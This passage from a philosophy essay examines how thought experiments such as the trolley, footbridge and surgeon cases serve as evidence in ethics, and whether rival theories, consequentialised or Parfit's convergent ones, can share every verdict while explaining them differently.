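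An imagined case must be possible, but it need not be realistic. Thomson imagined waking up to find that music lovers had kidnapped her and connected a famous violinist to her kidneys, and that he would die if she disconnected him. No surgeon could have done this when she wrote, but it is possible. If she may disconnect him, then a right to life does not always include a right to use somebody else's body. The case does not settle whether abortion is wrong, since pregnancy may differ from the kidnapping in ways that matter. It refutes only the argument that abortion is wrong simply because the foetus has a right to life.

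The second step in Williamson's analysis is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would be true if something else were true. People rely on such claims all the time. The essay describes a traveller who looks at a broken cliff and works out, move by move, whether he could climb it. On this view, philosophers who think about the surgeon use their everyday imagination and their ordinary ability to tell right from wrong, and need no special faculty of intuition.

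This is a good answer to anyone who finds thought experiments mysterious, but it does less to show that the verdicts are correct. Over time, falls teach people to judge cliffs better, but nothing comparable happens to people who misjudge the surgeon. The essay accepts that someone who is indifferent to animal suffering in real life will probably be indifferent to it in thought experiments too. So our verdicts on imagined cases are at best as reliable as our verdicts on real ones.

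### From the tram to the footbridge

The best-known series of imagined cases began with Foot's essay. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot compared the driver with a judge who faces a mob. The mob will kill five hostages unless someone is punished for a certain crime. The judge does not know who committed it, but could save the hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In each case one person would die instead of five. Yet Foot thought we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most of us would be appalled by the idea of framing someone.

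If we accept the verdict on the judge, we must reject the principle that we should always minimise deaths, and if we accept the verdict on the driver, we must reject the principle that we must never do what we know will kill an innocent person. Foot also checked whether we condemn the judge only because he corrupts the legal system. She replaced him with a private individual who kills somebody and passes the victim off as the criminal, and found this just as horrifying.

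Catholic moral theology already contained a possible explanation, the *doctrine of double effect*. It holds that we may sometimes cause a harm that we foresee, but that we may not aim at harm, either as an end or as a means. The driver does not need the man on the track to die, and if the man survived by finding a foothold at the side of the tunnel, the driver would not go on to kill him. The judge, however, needs a death, and would have to try again if the hanging failed.

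Foot had once found this explanation conclusive, but she rejected it because of another case. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but doing so will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. The sixth patient's death would be only a side effect, so the doctrine gives us no reason to treat the hospital differently from the driver. Yet it seems clear that the hospital must not make the gas. Foot concluded that the difference between injuring people and failing to help them matters most, and that the duty not to injure is stricter. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge and the hospital would be injuring one person to help others.

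At least one of Foot's verdicts was less secure than she thought. She took it for granted that if five patients each need a fifth of a scarce drug and a sixth patient needs all of it, the doctors must save the five. G. E. M. Anscombe disagreed in a short reply in the same journal. She argued that if the doctors give the whole dose to the one patient, none of the five can complain that the drug was owed to him, so the doctors have wronged nobody. Anscombe agreed that the larger number is a good reason to help the five, but denied that it creates a duty. Foot's argument against the hospital still holds, because it requires only that doctors may save the five, not that they must. But anyone who cites the drug case as proof that we must always save the greater number is relying on a verdict that a careful reader rejected.

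Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, added the most difficult case for Foot's principle that killing one person is worse than letting five die. The driver of a trolley has fainted, and a passer-by standing next to a switch can either let five people die or throw the switch and kill one. The surgeon has the same choice, so if Foot's principle forbids him to operate, it also forbids the passer-by to throw the switch. Thomson thought that the passer-by may throw it. If she was right, Foot's principle does not explain why the surgeon must not operate, and we need another explanation.

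Thomson also tested the idea that killing five is worse than killing one. Suppose the surgeon's five patients are dying because he poisoned them to inherit their money, and he now repents. If he cuts up the healthy patient to save them, he will have killed one person instead of five. Thomson was sure that he still must not do this. So a person is not always permitted to minimise the number of people he kills. At most, he may do so when all the possible killings are still in the future, as they are for the driver.

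One remaining explanation, derived from Kant, is that the surgeon uses his victim as a mere means and the passer-by does not. Thomson proposed testing whether a plan uses someone by asking whether it would still work if that person vanished beforehand. The surgeon would have no organs without the healthy patient, but the passer-by could still save the five if the man on the side track vanished. Thomson then changed the case so that the side track loops back to the main line on the far side of the five. The man on the side track is large enough to stop the trolley, which would otherwise come round and kill the five from behind, so the passer-by now needs him there. She thought the passer-by may still turn the trolley. If she is right, using a person cannot be what makes the surgeon's act wrong.

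This verdict is weaker evidence than the others. Thomson reported that some people feel less comfortable about turning the trolley when there is a loop, and she set their discomfort aside because she thought an extra stretch of track could not make a major moral difference. But a Kantian can say that the extra track does make a difference, because with the loop the plan depends on hitting the man. Thomson reached her verdict by relying on a view about what matters, so the verdict cannot provide much independent support for that view.

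In Thomson's last main case, you are standing on a footbridge next to a very fat man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path. Everyone she asked said that you must not push him. She had already noticed that the passer-by who throws the switch makes an existing threat to five people threaten one instead, whereas the surgeon and Foot's hospital introduce a new threat. But if you push the fat man, the trolley also threatens one person instead of five. So diverting an existing threat is not enough to make an act permissible.

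Thomson therefore added the condition that we may divert a threat from many people to fewer only if the means we use do not infringe any important right of those who will die. Toppling a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt, whereas moving a trolley from one track to another does not in itself infringe anyone's. Her principle fits the cases of the driver, the surgeon, the passer-by, the loop, the footbridge and the gas. She admitted that it was unclear to her why morality should contain such an exception.

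The principle became more complicated as Thomson tested it. You could make the fat man fall by wobbling the handrail, which in itself infringes nobody's rights, so she had to count everything you need to bring about along the way, including his fall, as part of your means. In another variant, a mayor has invited hospital patients to picnic on a disused track and guaranteed that no trolley will ever run on it. A trolley is now heading for five workmen, and the mayor could turn it onto the track where a single patient is having lunch. Thomson thought he clearly must not, and was greatly surprised that some people disagreed. She concluded that they must think the patient's right less stringent than she did. She may have been right, but if we can adjust the strength of the rights to suit the verdict, it is hard to see what verdict would count against the principle. And if we add a clause for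 each new case, we may be fitting the principle to our mistaken judgements as well as our sound ones.

### When Thomson changed her mind

In her 2008 paper *Turning the Trolley*, Thomson argued that the passer-by must not throw the switch after all. In Kamm's detailed account of the argument, Thomson gave the passer-by a third option, sending the trolley down another branch where he himself is standing. She argued that someone who wants to do a good deed and can make the necessary sacrifice himself may not impose it on someone else. So the passer-by may not turn the trolley onto the workman. He need not turn it onto himself either, because morality does not require anyone to give up his life for five strangers. He should therefore let the five die unless he chooses to sacrifice himself. Thomson thought that without the third option, he still may not impose on the workman a sacrifice he would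 refuse to make himself. Even if he would gladly make it, he may not impose it, because the workman has not agreed to it.

If this is right, the case that had refuted Foot's principle no longer does. Thomson therefore returned to Foot's explanation after rejecting it for decades. A record of her verdicts would contain both a yes and a no about the same switch. We cannot decide between them by counting, so we have to examine her reasons.

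Kamm thinks the reasons are not good enough. Suppose I put a shield around the five people, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill someone else. Kamm thinks I may do this even if I would not have used the shield if the trolley were going to bounce towards me. Or suppose five people are drowning, and I am too selfish to throw them my spare life preserver but am willing to throw them yours. I may be behaving indecently, but it does not follow that I must not throw it. In *Character and the Trolley*, Shaver similarly objects that someone may be permitted to do a thing even if he cannot decently regard himself as entitled to do it.

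Kamm also argues that Foot's principle would face a problem even if the passer-by had to leave the switch alone. Suppose the driver is at the controls and can avoid killing the five only by pressing a button that topples a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. He would be killing one person instead of five, so Foot's principle permits it. Kamm judges that he must not press the button, any more than you may push the fat man. If she is right, we still need to explain why a person may kill in some ways but not in others.

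Most people surveyed still think that the passer-by may throw the switch. Even so, Thomson's change of mind is evidence against the complaint that philosophers simply report their intuitions. She gave up a verdict that had made her famous because she thought it conflicted with her judgement about a different case. But her critics found further cases that counted against her new view, and it is not obvious that this process will end.

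### Does a factor always count the same?

Philosophers often compare two cases that differ in only one respect. James Rachels described a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance, and another man who goes in to do the same, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. The second man seems no better than the first. Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

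Shelly Kagan, in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), objected that this inference tacitly assumes that each morally relevant factor adds a fixed amount, so that a factor which makes no difference in one pair of cases makes no difference in any. But factors may combine in other ways. Suppose, for illustration, that letting someone die scores 10 for wrongness and killing him scores 20, and that we multiply the score by the strength of the victim's claim to protection. If the victim is innocent and has a claim of 1, killing is twice as bad as letting die. If he is a murderous attacker with a claim of 0, both score 0. Someone who looked only at attackers would wrongly conclude that killing is never worse than letting die.

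An example in McMahan's *Moral Intuition, Moral Theory, and Practical Ethics* suggests that factors do interact, although he does not present it as support for Kagan. It seems worse to kill a dog than a lizard, apparently because the dog loses more by dying. But it seems no less wrong to kill an old person than a young one, even though the old person has less life to lose. How much the victim loses seems to affect how wrong it is to kill an animal but not a person, or at least not in the same way.

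Counterexamples can refute a theory even if Kagan's argument is sound. If a theory implies that killing one to save five is always permissible, a single case in which it is wrong refutes the theory, whatever we assume about how factors combine. The argument is a much greater problem for philosophers who want to know how much weight a factor has. They would have to test the factor in many different settings, and might find that its weight varies. The surgeon case shows that saving five lives does not justify the killing, but not whether saving five million would. Foot was careful not to claim that injuring one person to help others could never be justified.

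### What the story leaves out

Jonathan Dancy, in *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* (1985), pointed out that an imagined case is incomplete in a way that a real one is not. If the man on the side track were real, he would either have children or not, and somebody could find out which. Since he is imagined, there is no answer unless the author adds one. Almost any further fact might matter, so we should be wary of applying a verdict on an imagined case to a real situation that contains much more.

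Thomson knew that missing facts could matter. She remarked that the five workmen might be gangsters in disguise who had tied the sixth man to the track, so she claimed only that the passer-by may turn the trolley other things being equal. Readers normally assume that a story contains nothing strange that its author has not mentioned, and if they fill in some detail differently, the author can add a sentence to settle it. On Williamson's account, not every detail needs to be settled. We can know that a picnic would have been a failure if it had rained without deciding how many drops would have fallen.

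Recorded judgements about real cases are incomplete too. A reader of the Dudley and Stephens judgment has only the facts that the court thought worth stating. But a historian might still discover something about what happened in the lifeboat that changes our minds, whereas an invented case such as the trolley problem has no further facts to discover. Real cases are also much more likely to draw our attention to a consideration that no philosopher had thought of, because people who invent cases include only what they already suspect is relevant.

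In *Internal and External Validity in Thought Experiments* (2016), James Wilson borrows two standards from the sciences. An experiment has *internal validity* if its result is due to the factor it was meant to test, and *external validity* if the result also holds elsewhere. A drug trial may provide strong evidence that a drug helped healthy young volunteers but little evidence about how it would affect an eighty-year-old with three other illnesses. Wilson argues that philosophers who use thought experiments have paid too little attention to external validity.

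Many people doubt that a man's body would stop the trolley in the footbridge case. If that is why they refuse to push him, their verdict does not count against consequentialism, since a consequentialist would also refuse if pushing him would achieve nothing. The usual remedy is to change one feature of the case and hold the rest fixed. Some people had suggested that we object only to the physical shove, so Kamm imagined a version in which a mechanical device drops the man, and her verdict did not change. This is the right kind of test, though one philosopher's verdict is weak evidence. Even if the verdict is correct and has the right cause, a hospital ethics committee may learn little from it, because hospitals have colleagues, rules and patients who can say no.

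How much it matters that a case is unrealistic depends on what we want the verdict for. A committee needs to know whether the verdict carries over to its own cases, but a philosopher who wants to refute a universal theory does not, because the theory already covers the imagined case. Someone who claims that the right act in every possible case is the one with the best outcome cannot dismiss the footbridge case on the grounds that such situations are rare. She could retreat to the weaker claim that maximising good outcomes is the right policy for human beings in roughly their present circumstances. Unrealistic cases would then have little force against her, but she would no longer be explaining what makes acts right in general.

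### Certain death and small risks

Barbara Fried objects in *What Does Matter?* (2012) that the trolley cases leave out risk. Everyone in them knows who will die under each option. Most of the harm people actually do to strangers comes from activities like driving, building and selling medicines, which expose many people to a small chance of injury, and nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. A principle against doing what will certainly kill someone gives no guidance about a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, and if we extended it to every risk, it would forbid most ordinary activities. Fried thinks that decades of work on trolley cases have distracted philosophers from the choices that matter most.

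Suppose that a government vaccinates ten million people against a disease, which prevents fifty deaths, but each person has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal reaction. About ten people will die from the vaccine, or one for every five saved, the same ratio as in the surgeon case. The vaccine also creates a new threat rather than diverting an existing one. Yet most people would approve of the programme. Neither Foot's principle nor Thomson's easily explains this approval, unless it treats risks differently from certain deaths.

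But the vaccine is an imagined case too, and we can vary it to find out why we approve. If we approve because each person is better off taking the small risk, our judgement may change when we suppose that the ten million are immune to the disease and that vaccinating them protects only other people. If we approve because people can refuse, it may change when we make the programme compulsory. Authors can also use this method without stipulating that outcomes are certain. Foot herself began with a statistical example, observing that we think it all right to raise the level of education in a country even if the figures allow us to predict more suicides, but not to kill people for cancer research.

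Foot also gave a reason for stipulating certainty in some cases. In ordinary life, a person who aims at somebody's death is more likely to bring it about than one who merely foresees it, so judging only ordinary cases may lead us to confuse the importance of intention with the importance of probability. If the death is equally certain either way, we can ask whether intention matters in itself. She added that in medicine the outcome is sometimes so certain that it would be a quibble to call it merely probable. Fried is right that philosophers have written too little about risk, but that is a reason to invent cases that involve risk rather than to give up invented cases.

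### What invented cases add to the record

Dudley and Stephens's conviction is one verdict on one combination of facts. We can change those facts and see whether our verdict changes. Suppose the sailors knew that no ship would come in time and that the boy would die within hours whatever they did. Foot's remarks suggest that killing him might then be reasonable. Next, suppose the boy was the healthiest of them and would have survived alone on the rainwater. If we now condemn the killing, it matters to us that he would otherwise have lived, and our judgement counts against a simple principle of saving the greater number. Finally, suppose everyone aboard had agreed to draw lots and the boy lost. Anyone who now changes their verdict thinks that consent or a fair procedure can make a killing permissible.

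No court has ruled on these three lifeboats, and a historian might never find real cases that differ in just these ways. Researchers can use invented cases to collect verdicts where theories disagree, including on situations that nobody has faced. But the people giving these verdicts don't hear from anyone whose life would depend on the answer.

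## Arguments that rival theories can share every verdict

Even if someone had correctly judged every possible case, more than one ethical theory might fit all the verdicts. Any theory that implied a different verdict on even one case would be false. New cases can separate theories that agree only on the cases judged so far, but here there would be no new cases to separate the remaining theories.

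### Verdicts and reasons

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, to separate a theory's verdicts from its reasons. A *context*, K, is a situation in which somebody has to choose among available options. A *rightness function*, R, assigns to each context K the set R(K) of permissible options. If Ann can keep a promise, break it or send a friend in her place, and only breaking it is wrong, R(K) contains the other two options. If everything she could do is wrong, R(K) is empty. A complete and correct record of verdicts would give R(K) for every context.

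A theory adds an account of which properties of the options matter, and how. Write N(x, K) for the properties of option x that matter in context K. Then:

x is in R(K) if and only if N(x, K) weighs at least as much as N(y, K) for every option y available in K

A utilitarian considers only how much welfare an option would produce, and ranks options with more welfare higher. Someone who thinks we must never violate rights considers which rights an option would violate, and permits only options that violate none.

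We can work out R from the reasons, but we generally can't work out the reasons from R, because different reasons can yield the same R, just as people with different values can behave identically. Dietrich and List give egoism as an example. On one version, Ann's welfare matters when Ann is choosing and Bob's matters when Bob is choosing. On another, the same thing matters whoever is choosing, namely the chooser's own welfare. Both versions require Ann to do the same things.

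Some communitarians think that different things matter in different societies, because social conventions determine what is morally relevant. Dietrich and List also prove, more generally, that any set of verdicts these varying reasons can yield can also come from reasons that are the same everywhere. Those reasons may have to include properties that an act has only in relation to its setting, such as conforming to local custom. So we could not tell from even a complete record of verdicts whether what matters varies from place to place.

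The two versions of egoism are so alike that they could easily count as one theory. It is more surprising that consequentialism might share all its verdicts with the theories philosophers developed against it.

### How to consequentialise a theory

Jamie Dreier and Douglas Portmore have both argued that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts. Philosophers call constructing this counterpart *consequentialising*, and Baumann summarises the method in a 2022 paper. The philosopher takes everything that the original theory treats as morally relevant and counts it as making outcomes better or worse. They then choose the weights so that the acts with the best outcomes are always the ones that the original theory permits.

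Suppose that five gunmen are each about to kill a hostage, and will stop only if Ann kills an innocent man, Bob. Many non-consequentialists think that she must not kill him. A consequentialist who counts deaths gets the opposite verdict, since one death is better than five. It does not help to add that killings are worse than other deaths, because there would still be five killings instead of one. The consequentialiser therefore lets the value of an outcome depend on who is choosing. Relative to Ann, let a killing by Ann score −10 and a killing by anyone else −1:

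- If she kills Bob, the outcome scores −10.
- If she refuses, the outcome scores −5.

The outcome of refusing is now better, so Ann must refuse. Relative to each gunman, only his own killing scores −10, so he must not shoot either.

With twenty gunmen, refusing would score −20, so Ann would have to kill Bob. That is the right result if the theory we are copying has a ban on killing that gives way when enough lives are at stake. To copy an absolute ban, we would have to rank every outcome in which Ann kills below every outcome in which she does not. Neither ranking fits Thomson's verdict that the surgeon who poisoned his five patients must not operate. To copy that verdict, we have to count one killing he commits now as worse than five he has already set in motion.

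Dietrich and List would not call the result consequentialism. On their definition, a consequentialist theory takes into account only properties that an option has in every context, whoever is choosing. They illustrate this with Bernard Williams's story of Jim, who meets an army captain about to kill ten people. The captain offers to spare nine if Jim kills one. Suppose that Jim and the captain each had to choose between Jim killing one person and the captain killing ten. If nobody may kill, Jim must choose the outcome in which the captain kills ten, and the captain must choose the one in which Jim kills one. A single ranking shared by both men cannot place each outcome above the other. Dreier and Portmore avoid the problem by giving each man his own ranking.

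### Where the recipe runs out

Some verdicts do not fit any ranking of the options, even one that is relative to the chooser. Dietrich and List borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen. At a dinner party, it would be greedy to take the biggest piece of cake. If there is a big, a medium and a small piece, you may take the medium or the small one. If only the medium and small pieces remain, you must take the small one, because the medium piece is now the biggest:

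R(big, medium, small) = {medium, small}

R(medium, small) = {small}

The first verdict requires the medium piece to rank as high as the small one, while the second requires it to rank lower. Giving each guest a separate ranking does not remove the conflict, because the same guest could face both choices.

Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that a theory cannot be consequentialised unless it satisfies certain formal constraints. Dietrich and List give one such condition, adapted from Marcel Richter's work on rational choice. An option x must be right in a context K if, for every option y available in K, there is some context in which x is right and y is available. The reasoning is that if x was right when y was available, x must rank at least as high as y, and if this holds for every y in K, x must rank at the top. The cake verdicts violate this condition because the medium piece was right when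 the small piece was also on the plate, but is not right when only those two remain.

A rightness function that meets this condition fits some set of pairwise comparisons, but those comparisons may not form a coherent ranking from better to worse. Brown and Dreier both discuss the theory that an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much welfare as every alternative. Suppose three acts would produce 100, 80 and 64 units. Both acts are permissible in a choice between 100 and 80, or between 80 and 64, but only the first is permissible in a choice between 100 and 64. If permissible acts are those with the best outcomes, 64 is as good as 80 and 80 is as good as 100, yet 64 is worse than 100. Most philosophers think this is impossible because "as good as" must be transitive.

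A consequentialist could reply that taking the medium piece when it is the biggest is a different act from taking it when a bigger one is available. If we describe the options that way, a ranking fits the verdicts. But if we may redescribe options however we like, a ranking will fit any verdicts. Suppose somebody tosses coins to decide which acts are permissible. We can include the entire context in each option's description, so that no option ever occurs twice, and then rank the permitted options above the prohibited ones. Dietrich and List point out that this ranking is just a cumbersome way of restating the verdicts.

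Whether every theory has a consequentialist counterpart depends on which redescriptions we allow. "Taking the biggest piece" is easier to defend than a description of the whole dinner party, because people cite it as a reason. Dietrich and List prefer to treat politeness as a relation between your choice and what else is on the plate, which makes the theory non-consequentialist on their definition. Dreier and Portmore claim only that *plausible* theories have counterparts, and might deny that a rule about cake is a moral theory. Dietrich and List doubt that all the exceptions can be dismissed as implausible.

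### Two other routes to the same verdicts

A non-consequentialist can also copy a consequentialist's verdicts. Baumann outlines this procedure, *deontologising*, in *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, a later chapter of his book. The non-consequentialist starts by listing everything that the consequentialist theory requires or forbids. This list is too long and particular to count as a theory, so they replace it with general duties, such as keeping promises and helping people in need, and add rules about which duty outweighs which. If the original theory requires killing one person to save fifty, the rules need an exception for that. Baumann expects the copy to become "byzantine" when the consequentialist theory departs far from common sense.

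Consequentialising handles new cases better than deontologising. A consequentialised theory includes every feature that the original treats as relevant, so it will match the original even in cases that nobody has considered. A deontologised theory copies the original's verdicts, so its rules for weighing duties may give the wrong result in an unforeseen case, or no result if none of the duties applies. Baumann replies that one can always repeat the procedure once the new verdicts are known. A complete record would leave no unforeseen cases, but people have to build their theories from an incomplete one.

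Derek Parfit used neither recipe. In *On What Matters* (2011), he developed what he took to be the best versions of three traditions:

- On the Kantian version, everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
- On the contractualist version, which he based on Scanlon's, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject.
- On the rule-consequentialist version, we ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.

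Parfit argued that the only principles everyone could rationally will are the ones that would make things go best, and that nobody could reasonably reject those principles. If he is right, Kantian contractualism, rule consequentialism and Scanlon's contractualism contain the same principles, so they imply the same verdict on every act. He compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides.

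The first step in this argument is easy to doubt, because the principles that make things go best overall may be very bad for some people, and it is not obvious that those people could rationally will them. The second step seems to conflict with Scanlon's refusal to add up small complaints, since someone with a grave complaint might reasonably reject a principle that does the most good. Parfit said he wanted to improve the theories he started from, and did not claim to be faithful to them. He also called his Kantian principle a contractualist one, which makes it less surprising that two of the three theories agree. He left out act-consequentialism, which judges each act by its own outcome and is the version of consequentialism that most clearly conflicts with common sense. In a later volume he tried to narrow that gap as well, but in the end rejected act-consequentialism.

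### Is it only a trick?

Baumann argues that consequentialising, deontologising and Parfit's argument all lead to underdetermination, because the theories still give incompatible explanations of the verdicts they share. For example, two theories may agree that Ann must not kill Bob, but the fundamental reason cannot be both the value of the outcome and what she owes to Bob. Baumann therefore disagrees with Parfit, who thought he had reconciled the three traditions, and with the consequentialisers who think they have shown that consequentialism is the only tradition.

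Thought experiments can therefore refute particular theories but not whole traditions. The surgeon case counts against classical utilitarianism, but a consequentialist can move to a theory on which a killing by the surgeon is much worse, relative to him, than the deaths it would prevent. No further case about the surgeon will decide between this new theory and the non-consequentialist one whose verdicts it copies.

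Robert Nozick considered a manoeuvre of this kind in 1974 and dismissed it as "gimmicky". In the philosophy of science, André Kukla devised a recipe that is certainly gimmicky. It changes any scientific theory so that the original laws hold whenever somebody is observing and different laws hold when nobody is. The new theory fits every observation, yet no scientist would take it seriously. Baumann thinks consequentialising is much more respectable. It relies on broad notions of goodness and consequence that Sen and the philosopher John Broome had already used, and its defenders did not invent it to create underdetermination. Some of them even think the new theories are better than the originals.

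Paul Hurley's objection is harder to answer. He argues that the ranking of outcomes in a consequentialised theory may be "an explanatory fifth wheel". We already knew that Ann must not kill Bob, and we picked the scores −10 and −1 to get that result. The scores did not help us discover the verdict, and it is hard to see how they explain it. Philosophers of science similarly call a theory *parasitic* if it relies entirely on a rival for its predictions and explanations.

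Baumann replies that this is a fact about how we came to know the theory, and that we might have reached it independently. Portmore suggests bringing our judgements about which acts are right into reflective equilibrium with those about which outcomes are better, so that the ranking is not simply a copy of the verdicts. This answers the charge that such a theory must be parasitic, but it does not show that the ranking explains anything. If Ann asks why her killing Bob is ten times worse, relative to her, than a killing by someone else, and the only answer is that she must not kill him, Hurley is right. The consequentialiser needs some other reason for the ranking, and the recipe does not supply one.

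Baumann accepts that recipes are not enough, and that theories philosophers developed for their own sake would make a better case for moral underdetermination. He thinks Parfit's three theories are an example. Each has its own account of what makes acts wrong, and nobody obtained them by copying verdicts. In science, one example would not be a serious problem, because a theory in biology covers only part of what science has to explain. But a moral theory is supposed to cover every act, so if Parfit has found the best theories, one example is enough to leave all of normative ethics underdetermined.

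### Whether there is anything left to disagree about

Dreier thinks that two theories which always recommend the same acts differ only in notation, because the notion of a good outcome is so closely tied to what we should do. Portmore is also a consequentialiser, but he disagrees. He thinks that moral theories are supposed to specify what makes acts right, so two theories that agree about which acts are right may still be different theories.

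In *Skeptical Repercussions*, another chapter of the book, Baumann compares Dreier's view with an argument of Quine's. If we swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, the new book appears to contradict the old one, since it contains the sentence "molecules are smaller than electrons". But the two books express the same claims in different words, and Quine thought we could treat any two theories that fit all the same observations as one theory in different words. Dreier's suggestion is similar. When a consequentialiser says that Ann's refusal has the best outcome, he may simply be using "best outcome" to mean whatever results from the act she ought to choose.

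Baumann thinks this works much better for electrons than for outcomes. We learn what an electron is from physics, so if two theories give the word different roles, we can reasonably conclude they are about different things. But we understand what it means for an outcome to be good before we have any moral theory. People can agree that an earthquake that kills five people is worse than one that kills a single person without thinking about what anybody should do. If "best outcome" has this ordinary meaning, a Kantian can reject a consequentialist's claim that Ann's refusal leads to the best outcome, even though they both think she must refuse.

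Dreier replies to a related objection with the example of a chess player who judges that a move is good. The move is good relative to her position in the game. She does not mean that it is good for the world, and she need not mean that winning would make her happier. So we do have a notion of what is good relative to someone. But the rules of chess settle what each player is trying to achieve, and it is much less clear what would make five murders a better outcome relative to Ann than one.

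### What could break the tie

R records only which acts are permissible, but we make other moral judgements too. We call some acts heroic, for instance, and Dietrich and List mention that a second function could record these judgements. Another example comes from Michael Walzer, who imagined a president deciding whether to torture a captured terrorist to prevent a series of attacks. Some philosophers think that the president should do it but will still have acted wrongly. A consequentialist thinks that if he should do it, it cannot be wrong. Baumann points out that the two sides give the president the same advice. A record that included judgements about guilt might distinguish the two views, though a determined consequentialiser would presumably try to reproduce those judgements too.

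Judgements about principles might also help. Many people find it hard to deny that it is always permissible to do what will have the best outcome. Philosophers call this the *Compelling Idea*. Most non-consequentialist theories conflict with it, since they forbid some acts that would do the most good. Portmore hoped that a consequentialised theory could keep both the Compelling Idea and the verdicts of common sense, and that this would be a reason to prefer it. Mark Schroeder objected that the idea is compelling only if "best" has its ordinary meaning. It is plausible that Ann may do whatever would be best for everyone, but on the consequentialised theory she may not, because that would mean killing Bob. On that theory, she may always do whatever is best *relative to her*, but Schroeder says he does not understand what that means, let alone find it compelling. Portmore responded with a revised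 principle, that a person may always bring about the outcome she has most reason to prefer. But a Kantian could also accept this if he thinks Ann has most reason to prefer the outcome in which she does not kill.

People also have views about why acts are wrong, and these seem to favour the other side. Emet, whom Baumann discusses, says that a consequentialised ban on killing makes Ann look morally fastidious. She refuses to kill Bob because a killing of her own would be so much worse, relative to her, than anyone else's. A Kantian can instead say that Bob's dignity protects him, and that nobody may kill him even to prevent more such killings. Woodard adds that the consequentialised theory has to assign very different values to similar acts depending on who performs them and when, and that such claims are hard to believe in themselves.

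Rawls's method gives us no reason to exclude judgements about why an act is wrong. If it seems obvious that killing Bob would be wrong because of what it would do to Bob, that counts against a theory that explains the wrongness in some other way. Such judgements may be weaker evidence than verdicts, since people are often surer that an act is wrong than of why it is, and philosophers are more likely to interpret the explanation in light of their own theory. But they are still evidence, so even a complete set of correct verdicts would leave out some of the moral evidence we have.

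Simplicity is another possible tie-breaker. Classical utilitarianism is simple because it counts only pleasure and pain, and a short list of commandments is simple in a different way. But a consequentialised theory has to include everything the original theory treats as relevant, so it loses the simplicity that made utilitarianism attractive. A deontologised theory loses simplicity too, as its rules for weighing duties multiply. Baumann concludes that one has to compare theories case by case.

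Baumann compares Parfit's three theories and finds no clear winner. They share the same principles and differ only in one fundamental claim each, and those claims look about equally simple. Rule-consequentialism does not gain from the Compelling Idea, because it sometimes forbids the act with the best outcome. Nor does it require strange views about whose killings are worse. Baumann admits that someone might find an advantage he has overlooked. He is also quick to set aside direct judgements about what explains an act's wrongness, which seem relevant here. If you break a promise to a friend, it is odd to say that this is wrong because general acceptance of a different principle would have made the world go worse. Many people would find it more natural to say that your friend could reasonably object. A rule-consequentialist will disagree, and there may be no neutral way to decide how much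 such judgements should count.

### A sceptical argument

Parfit thought that convergence was good news for moral realism. Critics often argue that if there were moral truths that we could know, thoughtful people would not disagree about them so much. If the best theories agree on every act, that argument loses much of its force. Baumann thinks that convergence creates a new problem for realists who claim that we have moral knowledge. In his 2022 paper he adapts an argument from the philosophy of science:

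1. Even our best moral theories have rivals with exactly the same verdicts.
2. Some of these rivals are equally believable.
3. When two rival theories are equally believable, we should not believe either.
4. So we should not believe even our best moral theories.

Baumann treats the first premise as almost trivial because it does not require the rivals to be plausible. It is not quite that trivial, given Sen's cake and the doubts about Parfit's argument, but a realist would not want to rely on either.

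A realist can reject the second premise by appealing to simplicity or another tie-breaker. Some philosophers of science reply that simplicity makes a theory more convenient but no more likely to be true. Baumann thinks that moral sceptics do not need such a controversial claim, because they have to show only that the best moral theory has one rival that is equally good overall, and the advantages of different theories may be impossible to weigh against each other. Such a rival may exist, but nobody has shown that one does. Baumann himself says that we do not yet know which moral theory is best, so we cannot know that it has an equally believable rival.

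A realist can also say that one of the theories is true even if we can never find out which. This is a sensible thing to say about whether the number of stars is odd or even, which we will probably never know because we cannot observe all of them. Baumann, following Crispin Wright, thinks that ethics is more like the meaning of words, where it would be strange if there were a fact that no speaker of the language could ever discover. What makes acts wrong is part of our everyday lives, so we cannot blame our ignorance on distance or poor instruments. The comparison will appeal to anyone who thinks that our responses help to make moral claims true. But someone who thinks that moral truths are independent of us has no obvious reason to expect that we can discover them all. Baumann concedes that his argument does not count against a realism that makes no claim to moral knowledge.

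In the book, Baumann also considers the view of some philosophers that one can reasonably keep a belief that equally well-informed people reject. He replies that doing so here would be awkward, because one would have to claim to know which explanation is correct while admitting that no verdict supports it over its rivals and that it has no overall advantage in simplicity or anything else.

A realist's most promising answer is that the argument doesn't threaten our knowledge of verdicts. We might know that Ann must not kill Bob without knowing which theory explains why, and most definitions of moral realism require only that we know some moral truths. Baumann agrees that underdetermination gives us no reason to doubt the verdicts. If it did, the argument would undermine itself, since the theories count as equally good only because they fit those verdicts. But he denies that the theories' agreement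 makes the verdicts more credible, since at most one of the theories is true and, he argues, a false theory gives a verdict no support.

This seems mistaken if we have reason to think that one of the three is true. Whichever it is, Ann must not kill Bob, so we can be confident of the verdict without choosing a theory. Before Parfit's argument, somebody undecided between Kant and rule-consequentialism might have worried that the verdict depended on the choice. If none of the theories is true, their agreement proves much less, but the sceptic would have to argue separately that none is true.

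Baumann's other reply is that a realism limited to verdicts would be disappointing. In the philosophy of science, Bas van Fraassen holds that we should believe what our theories imply about things we can observe and withhold belief from the rest, and almost everyone classifies him as an anti-realist. Baumann asks why the corresponding position in ethics should count as realism. One answer is that the two debates are about different things. Scientific anti-realists seldom doubt that there are tables, but many moral anti-realists deny that anything is really wrong. A philosopher who insists that killing Bob would be wrong, whatever anyone thinks, disagrees with them about something important, even if she does not know what makes it wrong.

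## What a finite record leaves open

Any record of correct verdicts is incomplete, because people have judged only a tiny fraction of possible acts. A moral theory also has to cover the acts nobody has judged.

### Counting the possibilities

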